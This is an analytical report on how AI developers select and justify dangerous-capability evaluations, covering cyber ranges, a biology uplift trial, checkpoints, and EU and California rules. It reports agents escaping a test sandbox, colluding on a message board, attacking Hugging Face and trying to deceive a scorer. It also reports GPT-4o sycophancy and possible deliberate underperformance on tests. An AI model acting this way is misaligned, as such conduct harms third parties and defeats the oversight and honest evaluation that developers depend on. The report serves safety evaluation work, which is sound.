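Meta starts by setting out the capabilities it expects each frontier model to have, the computing power it will require, the kinds of input it will handle and its planned release. It uses these to choose a reference class of comparable models, both its own and other companies', and evaluates those models too. Some capabilities prompt further tests; for example, once a model can code to a certain standard, Meta would typically evaluate its potential for cyber offence.

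Very early in training, a model may not follow instructions well enough for benchmark questions to be informative. Developers can still measure how well it predicts the next word in scientific text, which roughly indicates how much it has learned about the subject. The Forum recommends investigating unexpectedly low results as well as high ones, since the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming deliberately. Some developers skip these assessments for models trained with little computing power, except specialised models such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

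For cyber offence, Meta moves a model from simple hacking challenges to realistic ones if it solves 75 per cent of the challenges in any category, where a challenge counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. This trigger is sensitive, because a model that solved each challenge in only 13 per cent of single attempts would reach it (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). Until the harder tests are complete, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" and does not deploy it as planned, so a shortage of testing time delays the release instead of leading Meta to assume the model is safe. Meta's example of a result that would confirm the rating is a model completing one attack on a corporate-scale network within ten attempts, without setting off any standard alerts.

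#### Which version to test

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. OpenAI selects a checkpoint for testing if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release, but its framework does not specify how far into training the checkpoint should be taken. Results from a checkpoint are provisional. According to the Forum, developers cannot yet reliably infer a finished model's abilities from an earlier copy, and Meta typically repeats its evaluations near the end of training.

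Tests of safeguards mostly have to wait for the finished model, because late changes in training can alter what it refuses to do. So do tests involving the tools and features the developer plans to ship. But the developer can write the questions, recruit experts, measure human performance and build simulated networks months earlier. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November 2026, shortly before its release, on a simulated network that had taken five months to build. If AISI had started building the network when it received the model, its results would have come long after the release.

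Models still need testing after release. OpenAI's framework also covers significant changes to an existing model's deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights, if these changes mean the earlier reports no longer apply. Meta makes a preliminary assessment before trying a more capable model on a limited share of its users.

#### When internal use comes first

The small cell cannot begin until it has access to the model, so testing shortly before release is early enough unless someone steals the weights. Other scenarios can begin much sooner. The Forum singles out autonomous and deceptive abilities, and those that would be especially dangerous in the hands of sophisticated adversaries, who might be able to steal a model during training.

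For these scenarios, the deadline for testing is the first internal use that could cause the harm, such as staff letting a model run code with access to company systems. Meta's "critical" rating for chemical and biological risks partly concerns what a model could contribute before full deployment, through theft, internal use or its own actions. OpenAI's monitors for its Astra model, which also run during training and evaluation, read the model's written reasoning and can trigger a security response. Monitoring usefully supplements early tests, particularly since testing can itself cause harm, but the developer needs to think through the scenario beforehand to know which actions should raise an alarm.

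### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Leading language models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory whether a beginner with a model could do an expert's work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

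The main outcome was completion of all three tasks in the core sequence. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with either a large reduction in success or more than a doubling.

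Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 per cent with the internet and 40.4 per cent with AI. Because only 6.6 per cent of the internet group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12 per cent. The trial therefore does not prove that the models were no help.

Other measures suggest that they helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the internet group reached the step. An analysis designed after the trial pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval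 from 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks overstated the models' usefulness because experts write the questions. Experts know what to ask and can often recognise a wrong answer, but beginners may not. In one task the models frequently gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. A developer testing the small-cell scenario therefore needs to know what beginners can get from a model, which expert-written questions do not measure.

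The trial was still easier than the scenario in some ways, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous procedure. But a real cell might have more than eight weeks or a member who is unusually good with AI.

The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results don't rule out a larger effect from current ones. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which puts both new models at the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. Repeating the trial for every release would be very expensive. The participants alone spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, attending an average of 37 four-hour sessions each. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial, which is consistent with its proposal that developers use such studies to learn about current models in general.

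### A network attack in 32 steps

In cyber offence, models also did much better on single skills than on whole attacks, but their performance on whole attacks caught up quickly. AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. The range has no active defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alerts.

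AISI published its first successful run in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's model completed the whole 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. It also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges that each test a specific skill.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer checkpoint was better than the earlier one at this range, since two equally good versions would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A developer that tested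 only the earlier checkpoint might have released a considerably more capable model than its test results suggested.

By December, models had solved a much harder range, AISI's Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted route to the target. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

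Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution about the results. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but no security team, and one important Windows defence was off. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the results as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The results also would not by themselves show whether a model meets Meta's example threshold, which requires an attack that sets off no alerts.

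Some tests still show a gap between single skills and whole attacks. Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 20 of 22 narrow challenges at least once but averaged 59 per cent on complete attack workflows. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since solving a challenge once in several attempts is easier than solving it reliably.

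Testers also need to read the record of what a model did. In April, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was almost no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In Zero Energy, the configuration error made a success look somewhat more impressive than it was.

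### What testing part of a scenario can hide

A simple calculation shows why a partial test can be misleading. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and a model succeeds at each with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the scenario is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

If a developer tests only two of the steps, the model has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 probability of completing both. If the developer uses 0.64 as its estimate for the whole scenario, it will be almost twice the true probability.

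The true figure can also be much higher than 0.33, for several reasons:

- The model may be able to retry. With two independent attempts at each step, the chance of passing a step rises to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and the chance of completing all five to about 0.82. Retrying helps less if the model keeps making the same mistake or if a failed attempt alerts the defenders.
- A person may help. If the attacker can reliably do two of the steps, the model has to manage only three, and the chance of success is 0.8³, or about 0.51.
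- The steps may be correlated. If one underlying ability decides all five, a model that passes one step will pass the others too, and the chance of completing the scenario is 0.8.

In these examples, the same five step scores are therefore consistent with overall results from 0.33 to 0.82. The two-step result of 0.64 could be far too high or clearly too low, depending on conditions that the step scores do not measure.

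Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can greatly underestimate a model's chance of completing a long attack. Mythos Preview scored 73% on the expert-level challenges. If it had the same chance of success at each step of the 32-step attack, and the steps were independent, it would complete the attack about once in 24,000 attempts. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Many of the steps were probably easier than the expert challenges, and a model can often recover from a mistake within a run.

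Small improvements in each step also compound over a long attack. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, completing the attack 3 times in 10 would require a success rate of about 96.3 per cent per step, and completing it 6 times in 10 would require about 98.4 per cent. A test of individual steps would show a gain of only about two percentage points while the chance of taking over the whole network doubled. Developers should therefore test the longest part of a scenario that they safely can, and use the scores for individual steps mainly to find where a model fails. They should also report how many attempts the model had and whether a person helped it.

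### When a test stops separating models

A proxy test saturates when the best models get nearly everything right. It can then no longer rule out the dangerous capability or show which model is stronger. AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks was nearly saturated in May 2026. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate how long a task had to be before the models became unreliable.

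AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time. This is reasonable for tracking progress, but the results understate what an attacker could do with a larger budget. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on the ranges and expects performance to keep improving beyond that. A developer deciding whether to release a model should use the larger budget.

When a proxy saturates, the developer should treat the warning score as reached and move on to a deeper test. It can keep the old test as a quick check on smaller models, but it also needs a harder version. The Forum suggests designing tasks with graduated difficulty, though developers need to check the difficulty levels against results. Irregular sorts its challenges on real software and hardware into four levels, and GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard ones but only 30 per cent of the medium ones. It solved none at the top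 level, so that level can still be used to measure stronger models.

The opposite problem is a test so hard that every model fails. Partial credit helps with this. Hong and colleagues learned more from the steps participants reached than from the nine people who finished. Before any model had completed The Last Ones, AISI could compare models by the average number of steps they completed.

When models reliably complete a realistic version of the whole scenario, saturation shows that they have the capability being tested. If the scenario describes severe harm, the developer should then assess whether its safeguards are good enough. Building a harder scenario just to get a lower score would delay that work. A harder scenario is worth building if it corresponds to a higher capability threshold. OpenAI, for example, has separate biological tests for its High and Critical thresholds. According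 to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model did slightly worse than before on the High-level tests and made slight progress on the Critical-level ones.

A model may still be improving even when its scores are flat like these. OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being tested, and thezvi worries that such models may underperform on purpose. Before concluding that a flat score reflects a limit of the test or the model, testers should look for signs of deliberate failure and try other ways of getting the model to perform.

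Models that all pass a test can still be compared by how long they take and how much they cost to run. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but according to Help Net Security, the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures are relevant to a scenario like Meta's, in which the harm comes from making attacks much cheaper or faster.

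Testers can also change the scenario's conditions. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will give the next version of Zero Energy two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, to measure breaking in separately from what a model does once it has access. Testers could also add people who respond to the attack, which the current range lacks. Because such a range takes months to build and AISI's last one was solved the first time AISI used it, a developer should start building a replacement while no model can yet solve its current test.

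## Writing the justification and judging whether it is sound

A developer should be able to show other people why it chose its test scenarios. Test results can't justify the choice, because they contain nothing about the hazards the developer didn't test. The developer should therefore record its reasons separately while it is choosing the scenarios, before anyone knows how the model scored.

### What to record

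A complete justification has seven parts:

- The broad hazard list, including entries that reviewers thought far-fetched. Without it, nobody can tell a hazard that the developer rejected from one that it never considered.
- The screening criteria, with the date on which the developer fixed them and a definition of any vague word, such as "severe".
- The decision on each hazard, with the evidence and any dissent. A 4–3 vote and a unanimous one lead to the same tests, but a reviewer with little time should start with the 4–3 vote.
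- For each scenario, the other scenarios it stands for, and why a result in one is evidence about the rest.
- What the developer left out, including scenarios within a selected risk.
- The people who proposed and approved the selection.
- The events that would reopen the decision, described so specifically that a stranger could tell whether one had happened.

Most entries can be short. If a hazard fails several criteria, one line is enough. A hazard that fails only one deserves a full entry, because one mistaken judgement would be enough to exclude it wrongly.

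In the August 2025 version of METR's template for safety frameworks, the developer uses its model cards, the reports that accompany new models, to explain why it includes or excludes each risk. This is a good place for the explanation because the developer then has to review its reasons with every release.

### What the EU and California require

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. Signatories to the Code explain their choices in a framework and in a Model Report for each model. The institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

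California's act took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The duties below apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

The table is based on two unofficial copies of the legal texts, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* for the Code and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) for the statute.

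| Part of the justification | EU Code | California's act |
|---|---|---|
| Broad hazard list | The signatory compiles one and describes the process in its Model Report | No duty |
| Criteria | The framework justifies how the signatory decides that a risk is acceptable | The framework describes thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
| Decisions, evidence and dissent | Justification, estimates and test results for each systemic risk; no explicit duty to record dissent | Summaries of risk assessments and their results; no duty to record dissent |
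| Why a scenario stands for others | Results of risk modelling; no explicit duty to explain the choice of scenarios | No duty |
| What the developer left out | No explicit duty | No duty |
| Who decided | The framework allocates responsibilities; the Model Report describes how the signatory decided to proceed | The framework describes internal governance |
| What would reopen the decision | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold | Criteria that trigger an update of the framework |

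Both texts require much more explanation of the risks a developer assesses than of those it sets aside. Under the Code, a Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Code's nearest requirement for risks set aside is that signatories keep track of "key decisions" in risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. Signatories must keep their descriptions of evaluations and safeguards for ten years after a model goes on the market, but this period does not seem to cover the key decisions. A developer would be wise to keep both for the same period.

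In California, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer would therefore have to give public reasons for dropping a risk domain, but not for leaving it out from the start. Documents that satisfy California's rules may not satisfy New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, so a developer should check each text.

The two systems also differ in who can read the documents. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the complete framework within five business days of its approval, and the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The signatory may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it. The AI Office can allow the full report to arrive up to 15 business days late, but the signatory must still submit an interim version containing the justification by the original deadline.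 The public may see far less, because signatories publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

In California, developers disclose most of the information directly to the public. They publish their frameworks and, no later than a model's release, a transparency report. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the original for five years and, as far as the same concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

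### Who approves the selection and who checks it

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the Preparedness Framework. For its governance framework, OpenAI says that the advisory group, several executives and the general counsel can all propose changes, and the legal department oversees which ones are needed. Two boards then receive material updates "for oversight". Giving the legal department this role makes sense for a document that OpenAI wrote to meet legal duties, but lawyers are not well placed to notice that a new hazard has become severe.

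Under the Code, a large signatory can meet its duties on responsibility by assigning an executive to monitor risk management, provided that executive does not also run research or product development. The same separation would suit the selection of risks, where the person who approves an exclusion should not be someone whose launch depends on it.

Few developers have documented such a separation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, examined 12 frameworks. Only Anthropic's framework described a position similar to a dedicated risk officer, and seven frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors.

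*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts, and between 62 and 87 per cent agreed, depending on the risk, that third-party audits before deployment are effective. An earlier version of California's bill would have required yearly third-party audits of compliance from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The enacted provisions on frameworks and reports only require developers to describe how they use third parties. Under the Code, a signatory must justify not involving an independent external evaluator in its model evaluations, but an evaluator of the model may never look at the list of hazards that the signatory rejected.

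### How much secrecy is justified

Meta promises reports that explain its risk ratings, but it withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios. It has a good reason, because a list of the steps towards a weapon, with notes on where amateurs get stuck, would help attackers. Without those steps, however, outsiders cannot check whether Meta is testing the right obstacles.

xAI has published somewhat more. Its 2025 framework names five critical steps in making biological or chemical weapons, which it defined with outside organisations such as SecureBio and RAND, according to the Future of Life Institute. Stelling and colleagues call this the leading practice in the industry. It suggests that an outline can be safe to publish, although an outline does not let a biologist check the difficult parts.

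Security is a reason to withhold only part of the justification. Scenario steps and test questions can be dangerous to publish, but the hazard list, the criteria, the votes and the approvers' names mostly aren't. Attackers could learn from published exclusions which risks the developer doesn't test, but they can already infer most of this from the risks it says it tests. Outside experts also cannot correct an omission they don't know about. Developers should therefore publish these less sensitive parts, including the exclusions, by default and describe what they withhold, as California requires for redactions.

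Someone outside the company still has to read the dangerous parts. The Code gives the AI Office the necessary access, but that access is of little use without staff who can judge a laboratory protocol. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. A developer could also show its scenarios to outside specialists in confidence and let them publish their verdict. The Code's rules on independent evaluators who study a model after release offer a precedent, since a signatory normally cannot hold back their findings for more than 30 business days.

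Developers may also keep their justifications vague for legal reasons. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The act also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that openly records its doubts should therefore be safer from that ban than one that overstates its certainty.

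### Two model entries

A hypothetical developer has four criteria: a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and net new. "Severe" means 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in one incident. Seven reviewers vote on each hazard. In each entry below, the sentence an outside reviewer should challenge first is in bold.

> *Hazard 14, beginners make a known biological agent: included*
>
> A few people without laboratory training use the model to make and release a known agent. All seven reviewers judged that this hazard meets our four criteria, which we fixed on 3 February, before we tested any version of the model. Our previous model matched experts on troubleshooting questions, so we cannot rule out that this one would help. We test one scenario, in which the agent is agent X. This scenario also represents hazards 15 to 17, in which similar people make other agents. **Agent X is the easiest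 to make, so a model that cannot help beginners make it cannot help them make the others.** One reviewer disagreed, because she thinks agent Y takes less practical skill. The head of biosecurity proposed this entry and the risk committee approved it on 20 February. We will reopen the entry if a public biology tool supplies a skill that the model lacks.

Hardly anyone will object to including this hazard, but the sentence in bold is more doubtful, and because of it three other hazards get no tests of their own. Agent X could be the easiest overall and still require one skill that agent Y does not, so a model that fails the test on agent X might still help with agent Y. The reviewer should have a biologist who did not write the entry compare the skills each agent requires, and should talk to the dissenter.

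> *Hazard 31, automated phone scams: excluded*
>
> Criminals use the model to hold thousands of convincing phone calls at once and talk people into transferring money. Five of the seven reviewers judged that this fails our severity criterion, and all seven agreed that it meets the other three. **No incident would reach $1 billion, because each victim loses money separately.** We estimate total losses of $200 million to $3 billion a year, and the two dissenters would have judged severity by that total. The director of the fraud team is responsible for this hazard. The team tests every release with 400 scam requests, and our last model carried out 6 per cent of them. The head of risk proposed the exclusion and the risk committee approved it on 20 February. We will reopen the decision if a model carries out more than 10 per cent of the requests, or if we trace $100 million of losses in one year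 to our models.

The top of the estimated range is three times the severity bar, so the exclusion depends entirely on counting each victim as a separate incident. If the developer kept ransomware on its list and counted an attack on 300 firms as one incident, it should count a scam campaign by one gang the same way. California's definition also refers to a single incident, so the exclusion might be lawful there but still inconsistent.

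### Questions for a reviewer

The comparison with ransomware applies a test that works on almost any exclusion, which is to check whether the stated reason would also exclude something the developer kept. Anthropic's May 2025 policy left out persuasion as "not yet sufficiently understood", according to the Future of Life Institute, but kept models' ability to automate AI research, which is arguably no better understood. Anthropic might answer, perhaps correctly, that research ability is easier to measure, but the policy should then give that as the reason so that others can judge it. OpenAI's argument that persuasion needs solutions from society has a similar weakness, because OpenAI kept cybersecurity even though cyber defence also depends on thousands of organisations installing updates.

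A reviewer should also check whether the developer fixed each criterion before it knew the result. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds on cyber evaluations, and that the final framework, published that August, no longer contained them. The order of events does not prove that the result caused the change, but xAI could have removed the suspicion by explaining the change and reporting how Grok 4 scored against the old thresholds. A developer that changes its screening criteria can address similar suspicion by applying both versions to the whole hazard list and publishing every decision that differs. The reviewer can find the dates of changes in changelogs, but needs to compare them with the date of the model's first internal test, which may have been months before its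 release.

"Handled elsewhere" is an acceptable reason only if it names a process, a person responsible for it, a test and a recent result. The entry on phone scams has all four. OpenAI's plan to monitor for manipulation after release is a process, but its governance framework names no one responsible for that risk and no test of the monitoring. The reviewer should also ask what the other team did the last time it got a bad result. If nobody can remember a bad result, the test may be too easy.

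OpenAI says it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. This is good practice as long as a named person watches for these conditions so that the decision can be reopened. In the entry for hazard 14, the condition is a new public biology tool, which the developer could easily miss unless someone checks every few months.

Reviewers cannot recheck 200 exclusions in depth, but they can learn a lot from a random sample. If one exclusion in ten is wrong, a sample of 20 has about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of containing at least one wrong exclusion. The reviewers should see the evidence without the developer's decision and make their own before comparing the two. Otherwise they will tend to agree with the developer.

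### How outside assessors have rated developers

Stelling and colleagues give the most detailed assessment of how developers justify their choices. They scored each of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, using a scale of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent, where 0 means no mention and 100 means exemplary treatment. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged each to be, then combined them into four equally weighted areas. One of these, risk identification, covers how developers classify known risks, look for unknown ones and model the paths to harm.

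The median score for risk identification was 16 per cent. OpenAI had the highest score, 32 per cent, while Microsoft, Naver and Cohere each had 7 per cent. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, scored above 10 per cent for explaining why they excluded risks. Cohere did explain that it left out nuclear weapons and self-replication because studies of their likelihood are immature. This is a poor reason to treat those risks as small, because immature studies leave their likelihood uncertain.

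The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary framework that copies the best existing treatment of every criterion. Suppose there are two equally weighted criteria, and one company scores 50 and 10 while another scores 10 and 50. Each averages 30, but the composite scores 50. For risk identification the ceiling was 47 per cent, so a typical developer could almost triple its score by adopting its peers' best practices. The ceiling is probably a little too high, because the highest of 12 scores on each criterion is more likely to be one that the assessors marked generously.

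The median, however, overstates the industry's performance, because the researchers left out six other companies that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks and had not done so. If each of them were scored as zero, the median for risk identification would fall from 16 to 9 per cent.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little. Choosing between "partially addressed" (25 per cent) and "moderately addressed" (50 per cent) is a matter of judgement, and on a criterion that makes up a tenth of an area, that choice changes the area's score by 2.5 points. Meta and Google DeepMind were only one point apart on risk identification. Overall, Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave them 5 and 20.

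SaferAI is also not fully independent. The criteria come from a risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, and Campos and Papadatos worked on both that framework and the assessment. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. The researchers disclose both connections and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

The assessment excludes system cards, research papers and anything a company does without announcing it, so a company with a low score may still have good practices. The researchers checked whether a framework describes a process but could not check whether the process works well, so a high score doesn't mean that a company chose the right risks. The scores are also dated, since they cover Anthropic's policy from May 2025 and not its February 2026 replacement.

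The Future of Life Institute's indicator on risk identification summarises, without scores, the evidence from developers' frameworks under headings based on the EU Code. It covers eight companies and documents up to September 2025. The institute found no published framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Google DeepMind said it chose its risks based on "early research" into which areas were most likely to lead to severe harm, but the institute found no formal method for the selection. A reviewer can do very little with that reason because it contains no step to check.

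The two assessments differ on whether companies search for unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues gave every company between 0 and 10 per cent and wrote that none had a process for identifying new risk domains, but the institute credits Meta with looking for them in its expert workshops. Meta's low score may reflect a criterion that focuses on open-ended red teaming, but its workshops do seem to be the kind of process that Stelling and colleagues say is missing. Ratings from either assessment are best checked against the framework passages behind them.

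## How the selection leaves risks under-tested, and how to check for gaps

A developer can explain its selection carefully and still leave serious risks almost untested, for five common reasons. Developers drop risks they can't measure. Their criteria exclude harms that build up slowly. Their scenarios may involve the wrong actor or setting. A harm that combines two domains may have no team responsible for it. People also tend to build new tests for risks that already have many. Two incidents at OpenAI illustrate the first four problems, and a study of public benchmarks illustrates the last.

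### Hard-to-measure risks drop out

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, but also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before the release.

| Check | What it covered | Result or role |
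|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions, for instance about suicide | Could block a launch |
| Tests of hallucination and deception | Other kinds of misbehaviour by the model | Mainly tracked progress |
| Experts talking to the model | Whether its behaviour seemed right | Some thought it felt slightly off |
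| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI considered holding back the update because a few experts felt uneasy about it, but launched it because users' reactions were positive. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

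The user trial was a particularly poor check on this fault. OpenAI had added a training signal that rewarded the model when users gave it a thumbs-up, and it suspects that this signal favoured agreeable answers. The trial judged the model partly by the same kind of ratings. A test can't reveal that training has optimised a measure too heavily if a high score on that measure counts as success.

OpenAI had some reason to give measurements more weight than experts' impressions. Those impressions are vague, many probably don't point to a real problem, and a company that stopped for all of them would delay a lot of harmless updates. But OpenAI had not measured sycophancy, although it could have. Within a week of starting to withdraw the update, the company was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when the only evidence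 was a rough proxy or a tester's judgement. Before excluding a risk as unmeasurable, a developer should spend a few days trying to build a crude test for it.

Sycophancy was never among the severe risks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the case is weak evidence of how well the company tests for those risks. It is better evidence about the ordinary safety processes that developers cite when they leave a risk out of their frameworks. OpenAI admitted that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of tracked risks.

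### Gradual or diffuse harms fail the criteria

Sycophancy in a chatbot would almost certainly not meet the criteria for focused testing, because the harm to most people is small and builds up over many conversations, and no single event comes near thousands of deaths. However, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If the sycophantic GPT‑4o update had led one user in 100,000 to make a seriously harmful decision in a week, 5,000 people would have been affected. This rate is hypothetical, as OpenAI does not report how many people the update harmed. But at that rate, a week-long trial with 10,000 users would have had about a 90 per cent chance of containing no such case, so a developer can't rely on small trials to find rare harms in a huge audience.

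A partial remedy is to count how often a situation comes up in real use. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of hateful or toxic ones. Hateful requests are also more common, so by this calculation the model's failures on them come up about six times as often as its failures on self-harm requests. The method still leaves out how bad each failure is.

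Developers exclude gradual harms partly because they can correct such harms after release, and the sycophancy case supports this argument. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and had restored the older version by about Tuesday. It noticed quickly because the change was sudden. A slow drift over many updates would be easier to miss, so a developer that relies on monitoring to catch gradual harms needs a fixed baseline for that monitoring too. Some of the damage may also be permanent, since restoring the old model does not undo what users did on the updated model's advice.

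### Scenarios assume the wrong actor or setting

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. The models ran in isolated test environments as agents, which could use tools and work through long tasks on their own. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the isolation, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

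Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so they looked for ways to deceive the automated scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they carried out the attack mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

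In a typical cyber scenario, a criminal uses a released model against a victim. In this case, the model itself carried out the attack during the developer's own test, to get a better score. A developer whose scenarios all begin with a customer's request would not have tested for this. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction.

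After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. A test under product conditions would therefore have greatly understated the danger in the research environment where the breach began.

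OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. If that is right, no list of scenarios could be expected to contain it, and a developer might do better to spend its money on strong containment, which also protects against attacks that nobody foresaw. But parts of the combination were visible beforehand. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. A developer could easily have written a scenario in which an agent faces an impossible task and looks for a way to cheat, even if nobody could have predicted that a crowd of agents would form around it.

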